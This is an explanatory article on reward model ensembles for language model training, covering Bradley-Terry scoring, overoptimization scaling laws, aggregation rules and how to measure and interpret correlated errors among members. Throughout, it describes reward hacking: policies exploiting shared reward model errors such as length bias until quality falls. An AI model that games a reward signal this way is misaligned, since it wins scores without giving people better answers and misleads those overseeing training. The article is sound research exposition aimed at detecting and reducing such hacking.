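# Correlation among reward models and the benefit of combining them

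## What is a reward model ensemble, and what does redundancy mean in it?

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores a language model's responses in place of a human judge. Developers use one because training a language model takes many more judgements than people can supply. The scores contain errors, and a language model trained on them tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. As a precaution, developers often train several reward models and combine their scores. The set is called an ensemble, and each reward model in it is a member. How much this helps depends on whether the members overrate the same responses.

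### Learning a score from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two things than to grade one on a scale, so most reward models learn from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

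To turn pairs into a score, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It links the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given a prompt $x$, to the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred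 and $y_l$ is the other.

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no prediction. A reward model's scores therefore include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. This constant is harmless with one reward model but becomes a nuisance with several.

The labels are also imperfect. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A reward model can also learn a bias that its labelers share less strongly. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then looked at the edits that made a summary shorter. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested this way was biased towards length and preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

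### Putting the score to use

The policy is the language model that generates the responses being scored. The simplest way to improve its output is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the distribution of responses without changing the policy's parameters. Researchers measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. For best-of-n, the usual figure is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The divergence grows slowly with n, while the compute needed to generate the responses grows in proportion to n.

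Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead changes the policy's parameters, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of a model $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, which developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{sft}})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. According to Stiennon and colleagues, it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The penalty limits how far the policy can move toward responses that the reward model overrates, but it also limits movement toward better responses, and it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

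### Why optimization finds the errors

Suppose that a score equals true quality plus an independent error. The highest score among many responses is then high partly because the response is good and partly because the error happens to be large and positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split in terms of variance, which is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. When quality and error both follow a normal distribution, the share of a score gain that reflects real quality is

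$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. In this simple case, selecting more strongly for high scores still improves quality, but quality rises less than the score does.

Real reward models can do worse than that, because optimization also makes responses less like those in the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Quality can then fall while the score rises.

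To measure this without paying for endless human labels, they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labeled 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. As optimization against a small model continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

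$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. The set-up has stayed in use: *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) pairs a gold model of 70 billion parameters with learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that the results may not transfer to real settings, for instance because reward models correlate substantially with one another. An error that the gold model shares with the small one would not show up as an error at all.

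Human judges have seen the same pattern, however. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies to optimize one reward model to increasing degrees, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the originals. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences.

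Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a reward model's errors rather than by giving better responses. Overoptimization is its measurable form, in which the optimized score keeps rising while quality by a stronger measure stalls or falls. Formal definitions differ. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only when its true reward drops below that of the policy it started from. On Gao and colleagues' curve, that happens past $\alpha/\beta$, twice as far out as the peak. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a much stricter standard for safety, calling a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, no pair of reward functions meets this standard unless one of them is constant.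 Nearly any imperfect score therefore carries some risk of hacking, and the practical question is how large that risk is.

A good result on held-out comparisons does not show that optimizing against a reward model will produce a good policy. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that existing reward model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the optimized policies.

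### Combining several reward models

If the combined score is closer to true quality than a single member's score, optimizing it should do less damage. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this intuition with a bound showing that if the learned reward is close to the gold reward on average over the base model's responses, the gains from optimization carry over to the gold reward.

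Ensembles have been part of the modern method from the start. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, then normalized and averaged their outputs. In later ensembles for language models, the members often differ only in their random seeds. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, usually train five members on identical data, varying only the initial values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call this a finetune ensemble. In their pretrain ensembles, each member starts from a language model that had its own random seed in pretraining, the earlier and much longer phase of learning from general text.

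An aggregation rule turns the members' scores into one. Four are common:

- The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of members.
- The median is the middle score.
- The minimum is the lowest score, so a response does well only if every member scores it high.
- The mean minus a penalty for spread lowers the score of a response on which the members disagree. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance of the members' scores, and Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

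This example uses invented numbers to show how the rules work. Response A has a true quality of 1 and response B has a true quality of 0, so a good rule should choose A. In the second row of the table, a feature of B makes member 1 score it too high. In the third row, the same feature has this effect on all three members.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
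|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| B, one member fooled | 4.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.61 |
| B, all members fooled | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.97 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.84 |

Member 1 alone would rank B far above A. The median, the minimum and the penalized mean all rank A first despite member 1's error. The plain mean still ranks B first, though it reduces the error to about a third. If member 1 had given B a score of 2.5, B's mean would have been 0.8 and A would have ranked first. Coste and colleagues point out that the mean offers no guarantee against a large error in one member, while the minimum protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate.

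However, the minimum is just as sensitive to a member that underrates a good response. If member 3 had given A a score of −0.5, taking the minimum would have selected B even with only one member fooled.

When all three members make the same mistake, every rule selects B. The median and the minimum can't recover a correct score because no member gives one, and the spread is so small that the penalty barely lowers B's score. Eisenstein and colleagues give real examples of both cases, from reward models trained on conversations with a digital assistant. In one, a single member gives a positive score to an off-topic reply, and the ensemble reduces the error. In the other, all the members give positive scores to a long-winded reply that does not answer the user.

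### Redundancy, and a notation for it

A member of a reward model ensemble is redundant to the extent that it repeats errors the other members already make. For example, three identical copies of one reward model take three times as much compute to run as one copy and select the same response. Engineers use the word differently, for a spare part that can keep working when the main part fails.

Agreement alone is not redundancy in this sense. Three members that all rank A above B agree because A is better, and nobody would want to train that agreement away. The trouble lies in agreement about a mistake. To keep the two apart, it helps to split each score into parts, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, do. Let an ensemble have $J$ members and let a policy produce $n$ candidate responses to a prompt $x$. The score that member $j$ gives to response $y$ is

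$$r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the response. The offset $b_j$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. The error $e_j$ varies between responses and averages zero over the policy's responses to the prompt, because any constant part belongs in $b_j$. A tendency to overrate long answers, even one that all the members share, is part of $e_j$, since it favours some responses over others.

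Averaging the scores gives $q + \bar b + \bar e$, where a bar marks the mean over the $J$ members. The average offset $\bar b$ shifts all candidates' scores equally, so it cannot change which one wins. The choice depends only on $q + \bar e$, so a search over candidates can exploit the average error $\bar e$.

Offsets matter more for the other rules. In the version of the example with one member fooled, suppose 10 is added to both of member 3's scores, which the Bradley-Terry formula permits. The mean of B still exceeds the mean of A by 0.3. But the median is now 1.2 for A and 4.0 for B, so the median picks the wrong response because of an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein and colleagues guard against this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Afrin and Shihab point out that putting every member on a common scale over the whole dataset is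 not enough, because a member can still have its own offset on a particular prompt.

Redundancy is the tendency of the errors $e_1, \dots, e_J$ to be high together on some candidates and low together on others. Their average pairwise correlation, $\rho$, measures this tendency.

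## How is the average pairwise correlation of an ensemble computed?

The average pairwise correlation is computed from a table with one row for each response and one column for each member of the ensemble. It is the mean of the correlations between every pair of columns. The columns can hold either scores or errors. Scores are easier to obtain because they only require running the reward models. Computing errors also requires an anchor, which is an outside measure of quality to subtract from each score.

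### From a table of scores to one number

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several responses to each. Prompts from outside the training data are better, because members that learned from the same comparisons are likely to agree on them.
2. Score every response with every member.
3. Put the scores on a common scale, if the next step calls for it.
4. Compute a correlation coefficient for each pair of members, preferably among responses to the same prompt, and average it over the prompts.
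5. Average over all pairs of members.

An ensemble of $J$ members has $J(J-1)/2$ pairs. If $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between members $j$ and $k$, the average is

$$\rho = \frac{2}{J(J-1)} \sum_{j<k} \rho_{jk}$$

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained ensembles of eight reward models. For each of 50 prompts that the ensemble had not seen, the paper sampled 100 responses from the initial policy at a high temperature (a setting that makes responses more varied) and computed the correlation between the rankings from each pair of members. Eight members make 28 pairs, so 50 prompts give 1,400 coefficients to average.

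A smaller example, with invented numbers, fits on a page. Three members score five responses to one prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The usual coefficient is Pearson's. For each response, take the distance of each member's score from that member's mean, multiply the two distances and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances:

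$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i (r_{ji} - \bar r_j)(r_{ki} - \bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_{ji} - \bar r_j)^2 \, \sum_i (r_{ki} - \bar r_k)^2}}$$

Member 1's distances are −3, −2, −1, 0 and 6, and member 2's are −2, −3, 0, −1 and 6. The products add up to 48 and each set of squares adds up to 50, so the correlation is 48/50 = 0.96. Member 3's distances are −2, −4, 2, 4 and 0, with squares adding up to 40. Its products with either of the other members add up to 12, which gives 12/√2000, or about 0.27. The full matrix is

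| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Member 2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Member 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |

and the average over the three pairs is (0.96 + 0.27 + 0.27)/3 = 0.50. The diagonal stays out of the average, because a member's correlation with itself is always 1. Averaging all nine cells by mistake would give 0.67.

The average pairwise correlation can reach 1, but it can reach −1 only when the ensemble has two members. Two members can err in exactly opposite directions, but a third can't be the opposite of both. Afrin and Shihab give the lower limit for $J$ members as $-1/(J-1)$, which is −0.5 for three members and −0.25 for five. This limit follows because, if each member's errors are scaled to a variance of 1, their sum has variance $J + J(J-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation, and a variance can't be negative.

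### Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and the top choice

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures how similarly two members rank the responses and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Kendall's τ is the number of response pairs that both members put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 0.4 therefore means that two members agree on the order of 70% of the pairs.

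On the five responses above, the coefficients disagree about how similar the members are:

| Measure | Members 1 and 2 | Members 1 and 3 | Members 2 and 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Kendall | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Same top choice | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Response E causes most of the difference. Members 1 and 2 both give it 9, far above their other scores, so it largely determines their Pearson correlation. Without E, that correlation would be 0.60, member 3's correlation with each of them would rise to 0.85, and the average pairwise correlation would rise from 0.50 to 0.77.

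Ranks are less clearly preferable for reward models, although statisticians often switch to them because they consider this sensitivity to outliers a defect. A response that two members rate extremely highly is exactly the kind that optimization would find, and a rank coefficient shows only that E came first for both, not by how much. The size of that gap matters when the ensemble averages its members' scores. Pearson's coefficient also appears in the formula for the variance of an average, so it is the natural choice for such an ensemble, ideally with a rank coefficient beside it to show whether a few responses are responsible for the result.

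Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients suit questions about order. Applying an increasing function, such as an exponential, to one member's scores doesn't change them, though it can change Pearson's coefficient. Kendall's has the further advantage of being based on pairwise comparisons, like the data reward models learn from. Ties are rare for a reward model with a continuous output but common for a language model prompted to give a grade out of 100. A version of Kendall's coefficient called τ-b corrects for them.

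Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring response, so a researcher may care only about whether members agree on that response. Top-choice agreement is the share of prompts on which two members give their highest score to the same response. Two members choosing at random would agree with probability 1/n, so figures for different values of n aren't directly comparable. In one of the settings that Eisenstein and colleagues tested, members from different pretraining runs agreed on 78% of prompts at n = 2 and 26% at n = 64, compared with chance agreement of 50% and under 2%. One common correction for chance is $(a - 1/n)/(1 - 1/n)$, where $a$ is the observed agreement, which gives 0.56 and 0.25. Top-choice agreement also counts a near miss as a complete disagreement. For example, two members may both score responses C and D almost equally but pick different ones, with little difference in quality.

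### Right and wrong verdicts

Many evaluations record only whether a reward model got a comparison right. Each member then has a column of zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever it scored the rejected response higher. The phi coefficient measures the correlation between two such columns. If the members are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both wrong with probability $p_{12}$, then

$$\phi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

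The phi coefficient is Pearson's formula applied to zeros and ones. Suppose two members are each wrong on 20% of comparisons. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of comparisons. If both are wrong on 10%, phi is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) computed phi between the errors of nine language models that classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other. For each of 1,000 items, a model's error was 1 if the model disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The 36 pairs of models had phi coefficients between 0.16 and 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. Kohli preferred phi to Cohen's kappa, a common index of agreement beyond chance, arguing that kappa mixes up how often errors occur with how strongly they depend on each other.

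Phi also depends on the members' error rates. If one member is wrong on 10% of comparisons, another is wrong on 40%, and the second makes every error the first makes, their errors overlap as much as they can, yet phi is only 0.41. Two members with very different accuracies will therefore look less redundant on this measure than two equally accurate members whose errors also overlap fully.

The tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, assumes that a hidden continuous quantity lies behind each verdict and that the verdict is wrong when this quantity passes some threshold. It also assumes that the two hidden quantities follow a joint normal distribution. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between them that would produce the observed rates of single and joint errors. For the two members that are each wrong on 20% of comparisons and both wrong on 10%, it is about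 0.61, compared with a phi of 0.38. Phi is lower because it is calculated from the right and wrong verdicts alone, which don't show how far each case lies from the threshold.

The gap between phi and tetrachoric correlation is large in real data. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 language models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models' right-or-wrong columns had a mean Pearson correlation (mean phi) of 0.53 and a mean tetrachoric correlation of 0.78.

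Both numbers are correct, but they have different uses. Phi describes how the verdicts themselves vary together, so it belongs in a formula for the variance of a vote count. The tetrachoric correlation belongs in a model that assumes normally distributed hidden quantities. Chen reports confusing the two in an earlier version of the analysis. Given 0.53, a normal model predicted that all 67 models would fail on 0.16% of the problems, and given 0.78, it predicted 2.1%. Anyone comparing correlations from different papers should therefore check that they are the same kind before concluding that one ensemble is more diverse.

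Another practical drawback of the tetrachoric correlation is that researchers estimate it one pair at a time, so the resulting matrix may contain correlations that no set of variables could have all at once. Chen's matrix had this problem, and replacing it with the nearest valid matrix lowered the mean correlation from 0.78 to 0.74.

### Scales and prompt constants

Reward models don't share a scale. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports striking differences in the scale and range of the scores that models gave to answers to the same question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The paper compares models by Kendall's τ, which is unaffected by differences in scale.

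Within one prompt, Pearson's coefficient also doesn't require rescaling. Member 3 in the example scores about 11 points higher than the other two, but subtracting 11 from its scores, or halving them, would leave all the correlations unchanged. Averaging the members' scores or computing their errors does require a common scale. To see why errors need one, suppose two flawless members score on a scale twice as wide as the anchor's, so that a response of quality $q$ gets $2q$. Subtracting the anchor's score leaves $q$ for both members, so they seem to share an error with a correlation of 1.

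Afrin and Shihab standardize each member's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. They compute the mean and standard deviation on data not used for training, the search over candidates or the final evaluation. Converting scores to ranks would also give every member the same range, but they point out that this alone doesn't justify adding ranks from different members. If a one-point difference means different things at different places on a member's scale, they recommend learning a conversion from its scores to a common target, for instance with isotonic calibration, which fits an increasing curve.

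None of this removes the arbitrary constant that each member's scores contain for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues address it with an extra training term, equal to 0.01 times the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair. If the scores are 7 and 5, lowering both by 6 brings their sum from 12 to zero and keeps their difference at 2. Members trained this way should settle on similar constants, at least for prompts that resemble the training data. Another solution is to train the reward models on grades of single responses, which avoids the problem.

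The second solution, which works on any reward model after training, is to compare only responses to the same prompt. A researcher can compute a correlation for each prompt and average these, as in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, or subtract each member's mean score for a prompt from its scores on that prompt and then compute a single correlation across all prompts. The first method gives every prompt equal weight, while the second gives more weight to prompts where the scores are widely spread. With only two responses per prompt, the first method is unsuitable for most purposes because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1.

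### What happens when prompts are pooled

It is tempting to skip this and correlate two members over all responses to all prompts in one go. The result mixes two things. One is whether the members give high average scores to the same prompts, and the other is whether they prefer the same responses to a given prompt. Let $B_j$ be the share of member $j$'s score variance that lies between prompts. Then

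$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{B_j B_k}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_j)(1-B_k)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation of what remains after subtracting them. Take two members with 80% of their variance between prompts. If their prompt averages move together perfectly but their preferences within a prompt are unrelated, the pooled correlation is 0.80. If their prompt averages are unrelated but their preferences within a prompt correlate at 0.80, the pooled correlation is 0.16. So pooling can make an ensemble look far more redundant than it is, or far less.

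*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses, all from capable Llama models. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the benchmark supplied a reference label for each. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 when all responses were pooled, but 0.27 within prompts.

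Prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest came from agreement between GPT-5 and the labels about which prompts had better responses on average. These differences between prompts are real, and knowing them may be useful, but they don't help in choosing among four responses to one prompt. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. It achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

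This experiment compared one evaluator with a reference, not two members of an ensemble. But Landesberg also compared pairs of language models with each other, and the gap was there as well:

| Comparison | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and reference labels | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.2 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.2, all responses from one policy | 0.70 | 0.29 |
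| Scores and correct answers in mathematics | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The fourth row is based on only 24 prompts, so its figures are rough, but it is the closest to best-of-n in practice, where all candidates come from the same policy. It also has the widest gap. The gap is smallest in mathematics, where only 30% of the label variance was between prompts, so pooling had less effect.

Better calibration can raise the pooled correlation without helping to select better responses. When Landesberg fitted an increasing curve from scores to labels, the pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average across five judges, but the quality of the selected responses barely changed. An increasing curve can't reverse the order of two responses, so it can't improve a choice between them.

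Differences between prompts in average score may mean even less for reward models trained on comparisons than for a prompted judge. *Poolwise* (2026) correlates reward models' average scores for each prompt with the average human ratings, using separate halves of the responses for the two averages. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.31 on HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. On Reddit posts it was between 0.00 and 0.09, even though the human averages for the two halves correlated at 0.54. Whether a reward model scores one Reddit post's responses higher than another's therefore has very little to do with how much people liked them. A pooled correlation between two ensemble members would count any similarity in these averages as agreement about responses.

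### Which responses to use

The average also depends on where the responses come from, even with the same members and the same coefficient. Preference data often include pairs in which one response is plainly worse. Any competent member gets these right, which raises the correlation of scores and can make an ensemble look highly redundant simply because the benchmark is easy. Landesberg's benchmark had a fifth response to each prompt, written by a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, though GPT-5 was no better than before at telling the other four apart.

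Responses from the initial policy are closer to what best-of-n chooses from, and they vary less in quality. Under RLHF the policy keeps changing, so a measurement made at the start can go out of date. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 training steps and recomputed Spearman's coefficient each time. They found that the correlation among members' scores fell during training, and fell most when the KL penalty was weak. A correlation measured on preference data would not have shown this change. It is sensible to measure correlation on responses from the policy that the ensemble will score, and to report which policy that was.

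### Putting an interval around the average

With a limited number of prompts, the average is only an estimate. The example above shows how unstable it can be, since removing one of five responses moved it from 0.50 to 0.77. The standard way to measure this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by resampling the data at hand:

1. Draw as many prompts as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
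2. Keep all the responses to each drawn prompt, along with every member's scores for them.
3. Recompute every pairwise correlation and their average.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

The interval should be computed by resampling prompts rather than individual responses. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other in difficulty, topic and length, so 100 responses to each of 50 prompts provide much less information than 5,000 responses to different prompts. Resampling individual responses would treat them as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. Landesberg resampled prompts 1,000 times and obtained an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 around the within-prompt correlation of 0.27, which is fairly narrow because there were 5,000 prompts.

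It is also a mistake to treat the pairs of members as independent observations. Nine members make 36 pairs, but each member appears in eight of them, so one unusual member shifts eight coefficients at once. Dividing the standard deviation of the 36 coefficients by the square root of 36 would therefore misstate the uncertainty. Recomputing the whole matrix for each resample avoids this problem. Kohli did this 10,000 times, with items in place of prompts, and the published interval converts to a range of about 0.36 to 0.42 for the mean phi of 0.39.

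To compare two ensembles, it is best to draw the same prompts for both in each resample and record the difference between their average pairwise correlations. The effect of a prompt that raises both correlations then mostly cancels out. Afrin and Shihab pair their comparisons of aggregation rules by prompt in this way.

The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts. As Kohli notes, it applies to the particular models in the panel and the dataset they were tested on. Retraining the same ensemble with new random seeds could give an average outside the interval, and the only way to find out is to train more members.

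## Does correlation between scores show that reward models share their errors?

It does not. The scores of two reward models correlate whenever both models track quality, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Within one prompt, each score is the quality of the response plus an error, apart from a constant that has no effect on a correlation. If all members have the same error variance, and their errors are uncorrelated with quality, the correlation between two members' scores is

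$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \rho\,\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The denominator is the variance of one member's scores. The numerator is the variance that two members share, which is all of the variance in quality plus a fraction $\rho$ of the error variance. A high correlation between scores can therefore come from variance in quality or from shared errors.

### Equal score correlations, different errors

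Here are two invented ensembles of four members each:

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 3 | 1 |
| Error variance of each member | 1 | 1 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score correlation | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error variance of the mean score | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Averaging removes three quarters of the error variance when the errors are independent, but only three eighths when they correlate at 0.5. The score correlation is 0.75 in both cases, so it does not show whether the errors are correlated.

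A closer look at the scores would not help either. Dividing the scores of the ensemble with independent errors by 2 and those of the other ensemble by √2 gives every member's scores a variance of 1, and every pair of members correlates at 0.75. If quality and errors are normally distributed, the two tables of rescaled scores have exactly the same distribution, so no statistical test could determine which ensemble produced which table.

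What separates them is the share of score variance that comes from quality. Call this share $s$ and the score correlation $r$. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\rho = \frac{r - s}{1 - s}$$

If two reward models' scores have a correlation of 0.75, their errors have a correlation of 0.75 when quality contributes none of the score variance, 0.5 when it contributes half, 0 when it contributes three quarters and −0.25 when it contributes 80%. A researcher therefore can't calculate the error correlation $\rho$ from the score correlation $r$ without knowing quality's share of the variance, $s$. That share also depends on the responses. Two reward models with an error variance of 1 and an error correlation of 0.5 have a score correlation of 0.75 on responses whose quality has a variance of 1, but 0.95 on responses whose quality has a variance of 9.

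Low score correlation is also poor evidence of useful diversity. If two members have uncorrelated errors, and quality and each member's error have a variance of 1, their scores correlate at 0.5 and the mean of their scores correlates with quality at 0.82. Replacing one member with a scorer that outputs random numbers with the same variance as that member's scores reduces the score correlation to zero. But the mean then correlates with quality at only 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the remaining member alone. A developer who chose members for their low score correlation would therefore choose the random scorer.

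Error correlation wouldn't identify the random scorer either. The scorer's error, which is its random output minus the quality of the response, is uncorrelated with the good member's error but has a variance of 3 instead of 1. So $\rho$ is only informative alongside a measure of the members' accuracy.

### Relabelling shared error as quality

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't settle how much error the members share. The proof takes a few lines. Let $h(x,y)$ be any function of the prompt and response that averages zero over the policy's responses to that prompt. Add $h$ to the quality of every response and subtract it from every member's error:

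$$q' = q + h, \qquad e_j' = e_j - h$$

Each score stays the same, because the two changes cancel:

$$q' + b_j + e_j' = (q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = r_j$$

The new errors still average zero for each prompt, so they are as valid as the old ones. But the average error of the ensemble has changed from $\bar e$ to $\bar e - h$. Any statistic computed from the scores has the same value under both descriptions, so it can't show which one is true.

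An example shows how much room this leaves. Two members score four responses to one prompt, two short and two long:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Quality if longer is better | Quality if length is irrelevant | Quality if shorter is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B (short) | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (long) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| D (long) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

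The members' scores correlate at 0.80, but the same eight scores can imply different error correlations, depending on how good the responses actually are. If the long responses are better, subtracting quality from the scores leaves errors of ±0.5 with a correlation of 0, so the members are accurate and their errors are independent. If all four responses are equally good, the scores consist entirely of error, and the error correlation is 0.80. If the short responses are better, the error correlation is 0.94 and the ensemble scores the worse responses higher.

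A researcher can get around this result by bringing in an outside measure of quality or by making assumptions about what shared error looks like. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues (2026), as an example of the second approach. CARE treats scores as the result of hidden quality and hidden confounders that several judges share, and it can recover both without labels if its structural assumptions hold. The scores can't fully confirm those assumptions, since a different split between quality and error would fit the scores equally well.

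### What disagreement measures

Disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for a single response. It seems useful as a warning sign because anyone can compute it without knowing the response's true quality, but it can't detect an error that all members share. Such an error, like the true quality, adds the same amount to every member's score, so it drops out of the variance.

The variance of a set of numbers equals the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. Apply this to the members' errors on one response, then average over responses. If every member has error variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of the squares averages $\sigma^2$, and the square of the mean averages $\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$. Expected disagreement is therefore

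$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2 (1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

So a member's error variance splits into two parts. One appears as disagreement and disappears in the average. The other survives in the average and causes no disagreement at all. Someone who knew $\sigma^2$ could work out the surviving part by subtraction, but $\sigma^2$ is unknown without a measure of quality. With four members, very different ensembles can show the same disagreement:

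| Error variance of each member | Error correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 4.625 |

The average is 37 times as noisy in the last row as in the first. Reward models that agree perfectly may all be right or may all be making the same mistake, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

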